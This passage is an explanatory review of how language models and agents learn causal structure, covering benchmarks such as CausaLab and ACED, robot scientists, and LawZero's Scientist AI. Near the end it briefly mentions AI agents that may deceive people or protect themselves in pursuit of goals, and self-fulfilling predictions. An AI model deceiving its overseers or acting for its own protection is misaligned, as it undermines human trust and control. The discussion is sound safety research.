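Roy and Parbhoo's alternative leaves the language model unchanged and moves the choice of graph into an outside program. The procedure, called A-CBO, works as follows:

1. The model reads the statistical description and proposes several candidate graphs. The program gives each the same probability.
2. For every pair of variables, the program works out whether each candidate implies that setting the first would change the second.
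3. It picks the pair whose answer should narrow down the candidates most and asks the model whether the second variable would change. It asks three times and takes the majority answer.
4. It multiplies the probability of each candidate that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and that of each other candidate by 0.1, then rescales them to add up to 1.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until one candidate is almost certain or 20 rounds have passed.

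Suppose the candidates are the chain X → Y → Z and the fork X ← Y → Z, each with a probability of 50%. The program sends the query "Would setting X change Z?" A "yes" raises the chain's probability to 90%, and a second "yes" raises it to 98.8%.

This is the standard way to learn from experiments, but A-CBO runs no experiments. The model answers from the same statistical description it had at the start, and the chain and the fork are Markov equivalent, as the earlier table of four graphs shows. Roy and Parbhoo use this pair as their main example and state that the graphs are *not* Markov equivalent, although they also note that the two have identical descriptions. The description doesn't determine whether setting X would change Z, so the only sound answer is that it is impossible to tell. Repeating the question adds no evidence, but a model that guesses "yes" will probably do so again, and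 the program will count each repetition as independent support.

Roy and Parbhoo defend the method by assuming that the model answers questions about interventions correctly more than half the time. They argue that its answers then have the same logical content as a physical experiment. For familiar variables, such as altitude and temperature, the model may have learned the answer from its training text. But their benchmark labels variables only with letters, so the training text has no information about them. The hierarchy theorem also rules out deriving the effects of every intervention from passive data alone.

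Their guarantee of fast convergence also fails in simple cases. With eight equally likely candidates and a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives a probability of at least 92% of identifying the true graph after one question. But one yes-or-no answer can only divide eight candidates into two groups, so the probability is at most 25%.

On Corr2Cause, the loop raised the F1 score of GLM-5.1, an open model, from 34.2 to 93.2, slightly above the 92.0 of an older fine-tuned model. The procedure clearly helps, but the gain may come from writing out candidate graphs and checking them mechanically, with the questions about interventions adding little. Running the loop with random answers to those questions would show whether they matter. Roy and Parbhoo also cite earlier work in which reasoning models did well on such problems by following the PC algorithm in a prompt, with no outside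 loop.

The paper's main evidence that fine-tuning fails comes from a new test with 7 to 24 variables. A-CBO averaged 86.0% accuracy, while a fine-tuned model averaged 52.2% and fell to 35.1% on the largest graphs. But according to the paper, the correct answer to every question in this test is "no", so a program that always printed "no" would score 100%, higher than every system in the comparison.

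The test therefore measures only how often a system avoids answering "yes". According to the paper, "yes" is the correct answer for 16% of the full dataset's examples with 7 variables, rising to 46% for the larger graphs. If those figures describe the training examples, the fine-tuned model learned that "yes" was more often correct for larger graphs and was then tested on examples where "yes" was never correct. That alone would make its accuracy fall as graphs grew, whether or not it could tell similar graphs apart.

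## Letting a system run its own experiments

Roy and Parbhoo's loop chose sensible questions, but a language model answered them without new evidence. An agent is a system that chooses actions and sees their results. If its actions include experiments, each one produces new evidence, and the agent must decide which experiments are worth the time and resources they take.

### Expected information gain

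An experiment is useful if its result depends on which hypothesis is true. Expected information gain puts a number on this. It is based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p), summed over the hypotheses, where p is the probability of each

Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain one has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy beforehand minus the average entropy afterwards:

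gain = H(before) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result), summed over the possible results

Suppose an agent has narrowed the possible graphs to X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z, all equally likely. The entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. More observational data would not help the agent distinguish the graphs, because they are Markov equivalent. The table shows which variables would respond if the agent set one of them, assuming it repeats the experiment often enough to be sure of the result.

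| Variable set | If X → Y → Z | If X ← Y ← Z | If X ← Y → Z | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Y and Z | None | None | 0.918 bits |
| Y | Z | X | X and Z | 1.585 bits |
| Z | None | X and Y | None | 0.918 bits |

Setting Y gives a different result for each graph, so it removes all 1.585 bits of uncertainty. Setting X identifies the first graph a third of the time. Otherwise nothing responds, which leaves two equally likely graphs and 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 2/3 × 1 = 0.667 bits, so the gain is 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits.

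A single trial provides much less information when the links are noisy. If each variable copies its cause correctly 90% of the time, as in the earlier version of these graphs, one trial that sets Y to 1 provides about 0.27 bits, and one that sets X to 1 provides about 0.13. Setting Y is still the better choice, but the agent will need many trials.

The formula also covers only the hypotheses on the agent's list. Suppose the truth is that Y affects Z, while a hidden variable affects both X and Y. When the agent sets Y, only Z responds. The only hypothesis on the list that fits this result is X → Y → Z, so the agent's entropy falls to zero and the formula assigns no value to any further experiment. Setting X would expose the mistake, because Y would not respond.

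*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) addresses this problem with a method that chooses new kinds of mechanism together with the experiments that would reveal them. Under the noisiest measurements tested, the method kept 71% of the success rate it had with clean data. A method that could reject a failed theory, but chose its new theories and experiments separately, kept 57%. Some gaps in a theory were harder to find than others. For example, an agent can discover that an effect levels off by pushing the system into an unusual state. But if the system's behaviour depends on its history, the agent must first detect that its measurements are incomplete.

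### Children and the blicket detector

The psychologist Alison Gopnik studies how children learn about causes. According to *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, from Conversations with Tyler, her central idea is that babies learn like scientists, by running experiments and updating their beliefs. In *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, Goddu and Gopnik note that children, like only some other animals, learn to change their surroundings in targeted ways, and that they later develop abstract theories, which no other animal does.

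Much of the evidence comes from the blicket detector, a machine that Gopnik and a colleague introduced in 2000. It lights up or plays music when someone places certain objects, called blickets, on it. The experimenter secretly controls the rule. Under a disjunctive rule, any blicket turns the machine on, while under a conjunctive rule, all of them must be on it at once. Because the rule is arbitrary, nobody can work it out from prior knowledge.

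Children in these studies learn both which objects are blickets and what kind of rule to expect. Psychologists call such general beliefs overhypotheses (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026, *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*). A child who has learned that this machine responds to combinations can ignore many possibilities when given new objects. Preschoolers readily infer a conjunctive rule when the evidence supports it, but adults tend to assume a disjunctive one.

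Gopnik contrasts this kind of learning with AI, which she describes as a cultural technology. Alderete and colleagues cite a related argument that language models pass on what people already know rather than discover new causes. An agent that solved the blicket task by choosing its own tests would be some evidence against that view.

### Adults and language models with the same machine

Gopnik and a team of psychologists and AI researchers ran this comparison in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026). They gave 306 adults an online version of the task with four objects, and renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that nobody would recognise it. Afterwards, participants had to say which objects were nexioms and which rule the machine followed.

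A simplified version shows why the conjunctive rule takes longer to find. Suppose you know that exactly two of the four objects are nexioms. There are six possible pairs and two possible rules, making 12 hypotheses. If the rule is disjunctive and the nexioms are objects 1 and 2, testing each of them alone lights the machine both times, which identifies the rule and the pair. If the rule is conjunctive, no single object lights the machine. After three objects fail, you know the rule is conjunctive, but all six pairs are still possible.

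Testing two objects together is a better start than testing one. The machine lights up under six of the 12 hypotheses, so the test provides one bit of information, compared with 0.81 bits for a single object. The adults in the study typically began with single objects and gradually moved to pairs.

A third of the adults, the active group, chose their own tests. Another third, the passive observers, each watched the tests and results of one person in the active group. The rest, the passive proposers, planned their own tests but saw results from someone else's. Under the conjunctive rule, 69% of the active group identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers and 12% of the proposers.

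The active participants and observers had the same evidence, so the difference must come from how they used it. People who choose a test presumably have a hypothesis in mind, which the result helps them judge. Samiei and colleagues conclude from the proposers' performance that planning tests does not help unless you see the outcomes. But the proposers did much worse than people who had planned nothing, so planning one test and then getting the result of another may have confused them.

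The researchers also gave six language models the active version. The table shows how often each got both the objects and the rule right.

| Learner | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

Most of the models struggled with conjunctive rules, as the adults did, and often struggled more. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even the strong models remained below the top human performers, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 solved more conjunctive problems than the average adult, and its successful attempts took slightly fewer tests (10.4, compared with 11.2). Each model had only 24 attempts per rule (six arrangements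 of objects, four times each), so the percentages are rough. No model took part in a passive version, so the study cannot show whether models benefit from choosing their own tests.

Alderete and colleagues made the task harder by changing the rule partway through. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a structured plan for exploring, which produced most of the improvement in accuracy. They also added a monitor that used a second model to check whether a reliable rule had stopped working. If it had, the program sent the agent a message that the rule seemed to have changed. This helped, but the designers had supplied the hypothesis the agent was missing. Similar monitors did not reliably help when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the time.

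### Predicting a crystal without knowing its mechanism

The blicket task has one effect and a simple rule, while most scientific problems involve several variables that affect one another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, built a simulated laboratory of crystals with properties such as temperature and conductivity. A hidden structural causal model, drawn at random for each task, connects these properties and determines the crystal's resonance frequency. The agent proceeds as follows:

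1. It reads a few records of earlier measurements.
2. It changes one property of a test crystal and sees how the others respond. It can do this up to 12 times in the standard version with four variables and 20 times with six.
3. After each experiment, it writes down its current causal graph and its equation for the frequency.
4. It predicts the frequency of a second crystal, whose other properties it can see but not change.

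The researchers score mechanism recovery separately from the prediction, and give the agent's arrows an F1 score.

With six variables and only passive records, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of tasks, but its graphs scored 0.47. When it had some records and could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% but its graphs scored 0.80. In this comparison, prediction accuracy was a poor measure of how well the agent understood the crystals.

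Predicting the frequency requires only one of the equations. If the frequency is a base value plus a weighted sum of the five other properties, there are six unknown numbers, which can be calculated from six sufficiently varied records. The calculation is the same whether temperature affects conductivity or conductivity affects temperature. The low graph score is also partly due to the limits of passive records.

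An agent can also find the right arrows but get the equation wrong. When Yang and colleagues replaced the linear equations with ones that included squared terms, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable tasks fell from 48% to 24%. It found the arrows about as well as before, but its score for the numbers in the frequency equation fell from 0.59 to 0.25.

In another test, a program chose useful interventions and gave GPT-5-mini the results. The accuracy of its answers with four variables rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. The model seems to have used the interventions as extra records for fitting the frequency equation. The passive observers had a similar difficulty with the blicket machine, though their answers were also worse.

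*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tested agents in simulated worlds with altered laws of physics and found that accurate prediction and finding the correct law did not always go together. In five worlds with an unusual law of drag, every agent's predictions passed, but only one agent found the correct exponent. In five worlds with an unusual law of gravity, four agents found the exponent, but only one passed the long-range prediction test, probably because small errors in the other numbers built up over many orbits. The sample is small because only 22 of the 60 planned sets of trials had produced results.

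Besides scoring the graph, testing an agent's predictions on new experiments can detect a shallow answer. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which describes an agent that chooses experiments by a Bayesian method, scores only predictions about experiments the agent has not run. The reason given is that different mechanisms can predict nearly the same results for interventions, so there may be no single correct one to recover. This is a fair alternative if the new experiments are varied enough, because an agent that could predict the results of a wide range of interventions would have explanatory depth, whatever graph it wrote down. CausaLab's second crystal is an easier test, because the agent has to give the crystal's frequency, not predict what would happen if someone changed something.

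### Stopping too early

CausaLab's agents rarely ran out of experiments. In tasks with four or five variables, successful and failed attempts both left about half of the allowed interventions unused. Most of the successful attempts, however, ended with a hypothesis that fitted the agent's own data, while failed ones ended with a hypothesis that contradicted it.

If an agent chooses experiments by expected information gain but considers only one hypothesis, its entropy over hypotheses is zero, so no experiment seems worth running, even if the hypothesis is wrong. Yang and colleagues call this problem overconfidence.

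Their remedy was to make the agent check its final hypothesis against all the data it had collected before answering. Suppose it has concluded that frequency = 2 × temperature + 5, but one of its records shows a frequency of 31 at a temperature of 10. The equation gives 25, so the agent can tell that something is wrong without running another experiment. Adding the check raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on four-variable tasks from 48% to 60%. That is about six more correct answers out of 50, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the check takes little computation. If a wrong hypothesis happens to fit all the data, only further experiments can expose it.

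Newer models have similar problems. Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, asked agents to recover a causal graph with a limited number of interventions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved an F1 score of 32% and GPT-5.4 scored 23%. The PC algorithm scored 43% when combined with a simple rule for choosing interventions to orient its lines. The language models drew too many arrows, many of them wrong, whereas PC drew fewer and was more often right. But random graphs scored 24%, because the true graphs had so many arrows that random guesses often matched one. Deb and colleagues therefore present the results as a check on the benchmark.

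*EurekaBench* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents searching for scientific insights. The agents were very good at improving predictive accuracy, but on many problems the mechanisms they proposed violated basic common-sense assumptions. The agents often left assumptions untested and stopped without exploring further. Other AI agents judged the mechanisms, so the scores also depend on how well the judges reason.

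### Repairing a failing system

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested some of the strongest models of 2026 on diagnosing a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, that has started to perform badly. Each model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. It can measure 400 units as they are running, or set any combination of about 25 controls on a new batch of 400. It can also write code to analyse the data.

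In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12 pulses a day when the best setting is about 26. This causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves and reduces the yield. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and three other controls do harm at high doses. Canopy temperature and soil moisture are associated with the yield only because of a hidden confounder. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

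The names are realistic, but the benchmark assigns the causal roles at random. In another greenhouse, irrigation might do nothing, so the agent cannot rely on what it has read about greenhouses.

Chen and colleagues score a fix by the share of the possible improvement it achieves:

benefit = (result with the fix − result with no change) ÷ (result with the best fix − result with no change)

A fix passes if its benefit is at least 0.9, so in the greenhouse it would have to raise the yield to about 1,005. The agent must also give a causal account by naming a measurement that tracks the hidden cause, listing the variables that are misleading because of confounding, and saying whether raising each important control helps or harms. This is less demanding than stating the full graph and equations.

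Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra both repaired the system and correctly explained its fault in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open models stayed below 4%. Across the 12 models, only 55% of working repairs came with a correct explanation, so an agent can often repair a system without being able to explain the fault.

A simple program with no language model fixed 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, and 13% for random choices. The program takes one set of passive measurements, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose of the most promising one or two. It uses correlation only to choose what to test and decides the rest by intervening, so its score does not mean that correlation is enough. The random names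 may also have helped it compete, since an agent with strong expectations about irrigation could waste experiments on them. The program did badly at stating the mechanism.

### Where the investigations stop

The simulator can grade every setting an agent tries, so Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. The table shows the share of systems in which the agent reached each step, based on each model's first run.

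| Step | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause, by itself | 94% | 91% | 59% | 55% |
| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Tried a working fix | 50% | 44% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Also gave a correct causal account | 41% | 43% | 17% | 11% |

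The two GPT-6 models nearly always found a relevant control, but in about half of the systems they never found the right dose or the second control they needed. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed earlier, sometimes because it tested a control only in the direction that the misleading passive data suggested. When it did find a working fix, it also gave a wrong account more than half the time. Agents that tried a working fix usually recognised it, and recommended it 95% of the time.

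Some agents also failed to keep track of their evidence. On each turn, an agent normally sees only the latest result and its own notes, although it can run code on the stored data. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra the full history, the share of systems it both fixed and explained rose to 56%, from 41% in its first run. Qwen3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters, improved from 4% to 19%. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed more systems (52%, up from 39%) but explained hardly any more of them. GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve. Its results ranged from 22% to 43% across three ordinary runs, so small differences between models mean little.

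With 30 experiments instead of 15, Claude Opus 5.5 both fixed and explained 30% of systems, up from 17%. So the budget limited at least one model here, whereas CausaLab's agents left much of theirs unused.

The next table covers five of the nine kinds of system and shows how often the leading models fixed them. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 60 systems of each kind, and the other two models attempted six systems of each kind, three times each.

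| Kind of problem | What the fix requires | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause with one useful control | Finding the control and its dose | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Too much is as bad as too little | Finding the best dose | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls that work mainly together | Combining them | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes | Fixing both | 6% | 0% | 2% |
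| A treatment that helps one group and harms another | Treating the right group and fixing a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

Every model failed on the last two kinds, which both involve two causes. If each cause accounts for half of the loss, fixing one achieves a benefit of 0.5. This is well short of the 0.9 needed to pass, but it looks like a large improvement to an agent that assumes there is only one cause. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both. Claude Opus 5.5 identified exactly which group to treat in three of the systems with a mixed treatment, but left out the fix for the other cause each time.

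The GPT-6 models found it easier to fix systems in which two controls work mainly together, although that fix also has two parts. This is possibly because neither control does much alone, which gives the agent an obvious reason to keep looking. An agent that has fixed one of two causes has no such reason, and would need to ask whether anything was left to explain. The correlation program and the best method based on causal discovery did no better, and neither fixed any system of the last two kinds.

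Choosing what to investigate seems to be a separate skill from answering a causal question. In another part of the benchmark, the agent receives a specific question, such as which action would improve one outcome without harming another, and has four turns to collect data and answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90% on the main set of these questions when a program split the work into stages, yet it almost never repaired a failing system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored 41% in the same setup and 77% when it could write code instead. An active-learning program that chose its experiments to answer the question scored 96%.

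### Experiments in real laboratories

The first real example of a machine investigating causes by itself was Adam, a robot that Ross King and his colleagues completed at the end of 2005. They built it to study enzymes that yeast is known to have but whose genes nobody had identified. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes how Adam used a logical model of yeast's metabolism and databases of known genes to propose which gene might produce each enzyme.

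Growth experiments can test such a proposal. If a particular gene produces an enzyme that yeast needs to make a nutrient, then yeast without the gene should grow poorly until someone supplies the nutrient. Removing the gene is an intervention, and the result helps distinguish between the candidates.

Adam chose experiments that would distinguish between its hypotheses, ran them with robotic equipment, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. Choosing experiments this way follows the same principle as expected information gain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycle of hypothesis and experiment. Adam did this long before modern language models, but only within a narrow area that its designers had described in logic.

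King's group has since added language models to the approach. A Chalmers University of Technology news article, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), describes a system that starts with the yeast genome, yeast metabolism and earlier studies. The system picks promising questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and refines its hypotheses. The group's journal article, *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (2026), explains that language models often handle logical structure poorly, so the researchers guide them with formal vocabularies, learned logical rules and limits on which experiments are possible. Automated equipment grows the cells and measures the small molecules they produce.

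The researchers expect such systems to take over more of the routine cycles of proposing and testing hypotheses. King says people are still essential for setting priorities, judging the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. Other systems leave more of the work to people. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes a team of language-model agents that generate and rank hypotheses under expert supervision. Scientists then tested some of these hypotheses in laboratory experiments in three areas of biomedicine.

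Laboratory researchers have no answer key, so they have to judge a proposed mechanism by whether it correctly predicts the results of further experiments. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each biomedical experiment is slow and expensive and may settle only part of the question. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can often check a proposed answer immediately and at almost no cost.

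Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that the evidence of systems going all the way from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal. She suggests that scientists choose which experiments to run while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This record would also give an agent the kind of history that helped GPT-6 Astra repair more systems.

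## Choosing a training goal that favours explanation

Agents in CausaLab and ACED often predicted or repaired a system without being able to explain it. An ordinary training goal would not have penalised this, because an agent that uses a shortcut earns the same reward as one that learns the mechanism if both predict equally well. A goal that favours the mechanism has to score something an agent does better when it knows the mechanism. Researchers have tried requiring success under changed conditions, asking for a probability for each competing explanation, scoring the mechanism the agent states, and rewarding curiosity.

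### Success under many changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent that copes well with enough different changes must have learned the causes of whatever its success depends on. In their setting, an agent sees some information, makes a decision and receives a payoff. Its regret is the gap between the best possible average payoff and its own. The changes are interventions on the environment, such as fixing a variable, adding 5 to it, or applying one of two such interventions with a stated probability.

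By the theorem, someone who knows the payoff rule and the agent's best decision after every such change can, for almost all environments, work out the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the payoff.

The proof treats the agent's choices like bets, which reveal the probabilities behind them. Recall the two variables that agree in 90% of records, where either X causes Y or Y causes X. Suppose the agent bets on Y. A correct bet on 1 pays 2, and a correct bet on 0 pays 1. We tell the agent that someone will set X to 1 with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to 0. Write p for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Y will then be 1 with probability qp, so:

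average payoff from betting on 1 = 2qp

average payoff from betting on 0 = 1 − qp

The two are equal when q = 1/(3p). We raise q from zero and note where the agent switches its bet from 0 to 1. If it switches at 37%, p is 0.9 and X affects Y; if it switches at 67%, p is 0.5 and X doesn't affect Y. This doesn't require observing X or Y, or looking inside the agent. The full proof repeats this for one variable at a time, holding the others fixed, and works backwards from the payoff to its more distant causes.

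Real agents are imperfect. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch a little early or late, because the two bets pay almost the same near the switching point. Our estimate of p could then be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.95, or from 0.82 to 1 with twice the regret. Richens and Everitt proved that, in general, the error grows in proportion to regret when regret is small. The agent's behaviour can also fail to reveal weak effects. If Y copied X only 52% of the time, an agent with a regret of 0.05 could behave exactly as if X had no effect.

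The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed and that its decision doesn't affect the environment. The first assumption makes the task easier, so an agent that had to detect the change itself would need at least as much knowledge. The second is true of labelling an X-ray but not of driving a car. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended the result to decisions that do affect the environment, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026).

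The required range of changes is also very wide because it includes interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor has to judge each patient's risk from the first day, without experimenting. To do this well after any such move, the doctor must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

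The theorem describes agents that already succeed and does not provide a way to train them. It implies that some training data can never be enough. A classifier that has seen labelled images from only one hospital can't generally tell whether the disease affects the image or the reverse, so no training method can prepare it for every change. Unlabelled images from other hospitals might help, because if the disease affects the image, a hospital where the disease is more common will have different images. Invariant risk minimization was designed to use such differences between environments. It performed poorly, but it had only a few environments to learn from.

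### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment the same and varied the agent's goals. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, and the agent must achieve every goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success. The agent can see the whole environment, and what happens next depends only on the current state and its action. Somebody who knows how the agent responds to different goals can then estimate P, the probability that an action leads to a given state, with an error of at most:

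√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 steps, and at most 0.02 for one that can handle 1,001.

The proof again relies on forced choices. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. We tell the agent that its first action must commit it to one of two goals, either that the door opens more than 60 times in 100 pulls or that it opens 60 times or fewer. A competent agent's choice shows whether the lever works more or less than about 60% of the time. Repeating the test with other thresholds narrows the estimate.

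An agent that pursues only goals it can reach with its very next action needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work. It would choose lever A over lever B whether they work 90% and 20% of the time or 3% and 2% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about how large any of these probabilities are. Training for distant results therefore puts more pressure on a system to model its environment than training for immediate ones.

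Such an agent doesn't need a full causal graph. Suppose each state of a greenhouse includes its humidity and the amount of mould. An agent could know exactly how every control changes both, and reach any goal, without knowing whether humidity causes mould. It would need to know that only if someone changed the humidity in a way its controls couldn't. So adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals.

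Both theorems require agents to be competent in every situation they cover, and real agents are not. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and these agents failed completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover an accurate model from them, as long as the agents did well on average over long sequences.

### Agents that have to remember

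In practice, nobody tells an agent which environment it is in. Yamin and colleagues proved that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does well in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them. They also proved that if the agent's success at a rich enough set of simple test goals can be predicted from its memory, that memory contains enough information to work out what each action would do next.

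They tested this in a simulated corridor that ends in a fork. The agent has to reach either the upper or the lower end, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agent can only find out whether they are swapped by trying one. An agent that picks a direction at random will succeed half the time.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last three steps | 88% |
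| Recurrent memory of positions | 75% |
| Recurrent memory of positions and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but knows whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Recurrent memory, and knows whether the controls are swapped | 78% |

The agent without memory did worse than guessing because it often failed to choose a direction at the fork before time ran out. When the agents first reached the fork, their internal states did not show which controls were in force, because they had no evidence yet. After the agents with memory had tried one direction and come back, a simple probe could identify the controls from their internal states at least 97% of the time. Recurrent agents did about as well whether or not they were told the controls at the start, so their failures probably came from how hard they were to train rather than from difficulty in working out the controls. With only eight training runs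 per agent, the smaller differences in the table mean little.

### Why a recoverable model may not be an explanation

According to these theorems, somebody could reconstruct a model from a capable agent's choices. But the agent need not contain anything like a graph or be able to state one. A table listing the best decision after every possible change would meet Richens and Everitt's condition as well as a physicist would. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not show whether an agent uses the model to plan or what the agent can be said to know.

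Reconstructing the model could also require a huge number of questions about hypothetical changes. Asking the agent to explain itself would be quicker, but its answer might not match what it has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies this problem for variables that the developers cannot observe, using Richens and Everitt's definition of an agent.

An agent could also meet the theorems' conditions without ever choosing an experiment, if its training happened to cover enough changes. Requiring systems to succeed under many changes therefore favours those that have learned causal information, but not necessarily those that seek it or can communicate it to people.

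### A probability for every explanation

Another training goal is to produce explanations and estimate how likely each is to be true. The best-known plan for this is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio is developing at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a safer alternative to AI agents, which may deceive people or protect themselves in pursuit of a goal. Scientist AI would not act in the world. One part of it would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

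The system would weigh its theories by Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory after seeing the data ∝ weight beforehand × probability the theory gave to the data

The starting weights favour theories with short descriptions. If each extra bit of description halves a theory's weight, then of two theories that fit the data equally well, one that is ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times the weight. This can favour a mechanism over a shortcut. A law of gravitation that covers a thousand solar systems is much shorter than a thousand separate curves that fit just as well.

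It can't break every tie, though. The two graphs that fit the hospital's undated table are about equally short, so each would keep about half the weight no matter how many records arrived. Depending on the graph, the drug would either raise the recovery rate by ten points or lower it by twenty. A system that reported both possibilities would be more useful than one that picked a graph or gave only the average, a drop of five points.

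Breaking the tie requires an experiment, but the system would not have to run it or have the goal of obtaining its result. A separate program could use the system's probabilities to calculate the expected information gain of each possible experiment, and scientists could decide which to run. Bengio and colleagues argue that designing experiments would then not require agents trained by reinforcement learning.

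### How Scientist AI would work

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes a more detailed design. A neural network called the Predictor takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the output 0.05.

Before training, software would sort the data into facts and claims. Measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs would count as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as something somebody said, with the source and date. This could help with social science studies that overstate causes. If an article said that social media causes anxiety, the training data would record only that the article said so. The system would then have to estimate whether the claim is true, and one possible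 explanation for the article's claim would be a study that overstated its findings.

A second component, the Explainer, suggests statements that might bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Suppose someone asks whether the hospital's drug helps. The Explainer might suggest the statement "nurses recorded severity before treatment". If the Predictor gives this an 80% chance of being true, gives the drug a 95% chance of helping if it is true, and a 5% chance if it is false, the answer is:

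0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%

A reader can see which statement the answer depends on and check the nurses' notes. The training goal also penalises inconsistent probabilities, so it should penalise an explanation that sounds good but doesn't support the conclusion.

The design separates explaining from acting through a rule called consequence invariance. Training can reward the Predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, never for what happens after someone uses its answers. If later events could affect the reward, training might favour self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Observations made after the Predictor's release could be added to the data for a later version, but only as further facts to explain.

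### What exists so far, and the objections

By late 2026, Scientist AI was still mostly a design. The July paper sets out requirements for the software that sorts facts from claims, but does not give a finished method. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to help train and evaluate core components. A project description from MATS, a research training programme, lists two parts of the planned system: a tool for splitting text into attributed statements and an estimator of the Predictor's uncertainty. LawZero's research page lists one experiment, which tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal states. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems.

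So no experiment has tested the central idea, that such training would produce explanations that hold up in new conditions. Bengio and colleagues answer several objections, but some of their answers depend on assumptions that they say still need testing. One objection is that most of the data outside science would be claims, so the Predictor would rarely see a confirmed fact. They reply that training would always make it consider whether each claim is true, and they expect it to favour true statements because a single fact can explain many people's claims. That is plausible for the boiling point of water, but less certain for a popular mistake that thousands of people copied from the same source, where a good explanation has to include the copying.

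They also concede that the network might hold information it can't express in words, which the Explainer would miss. Exact calculation over so many theories is impossible, so their accuracy results describe what happens as computing power and data grow without limit. Any real Predictor would only approximate the right probabilities.

The paper's main safety result has this form:

chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

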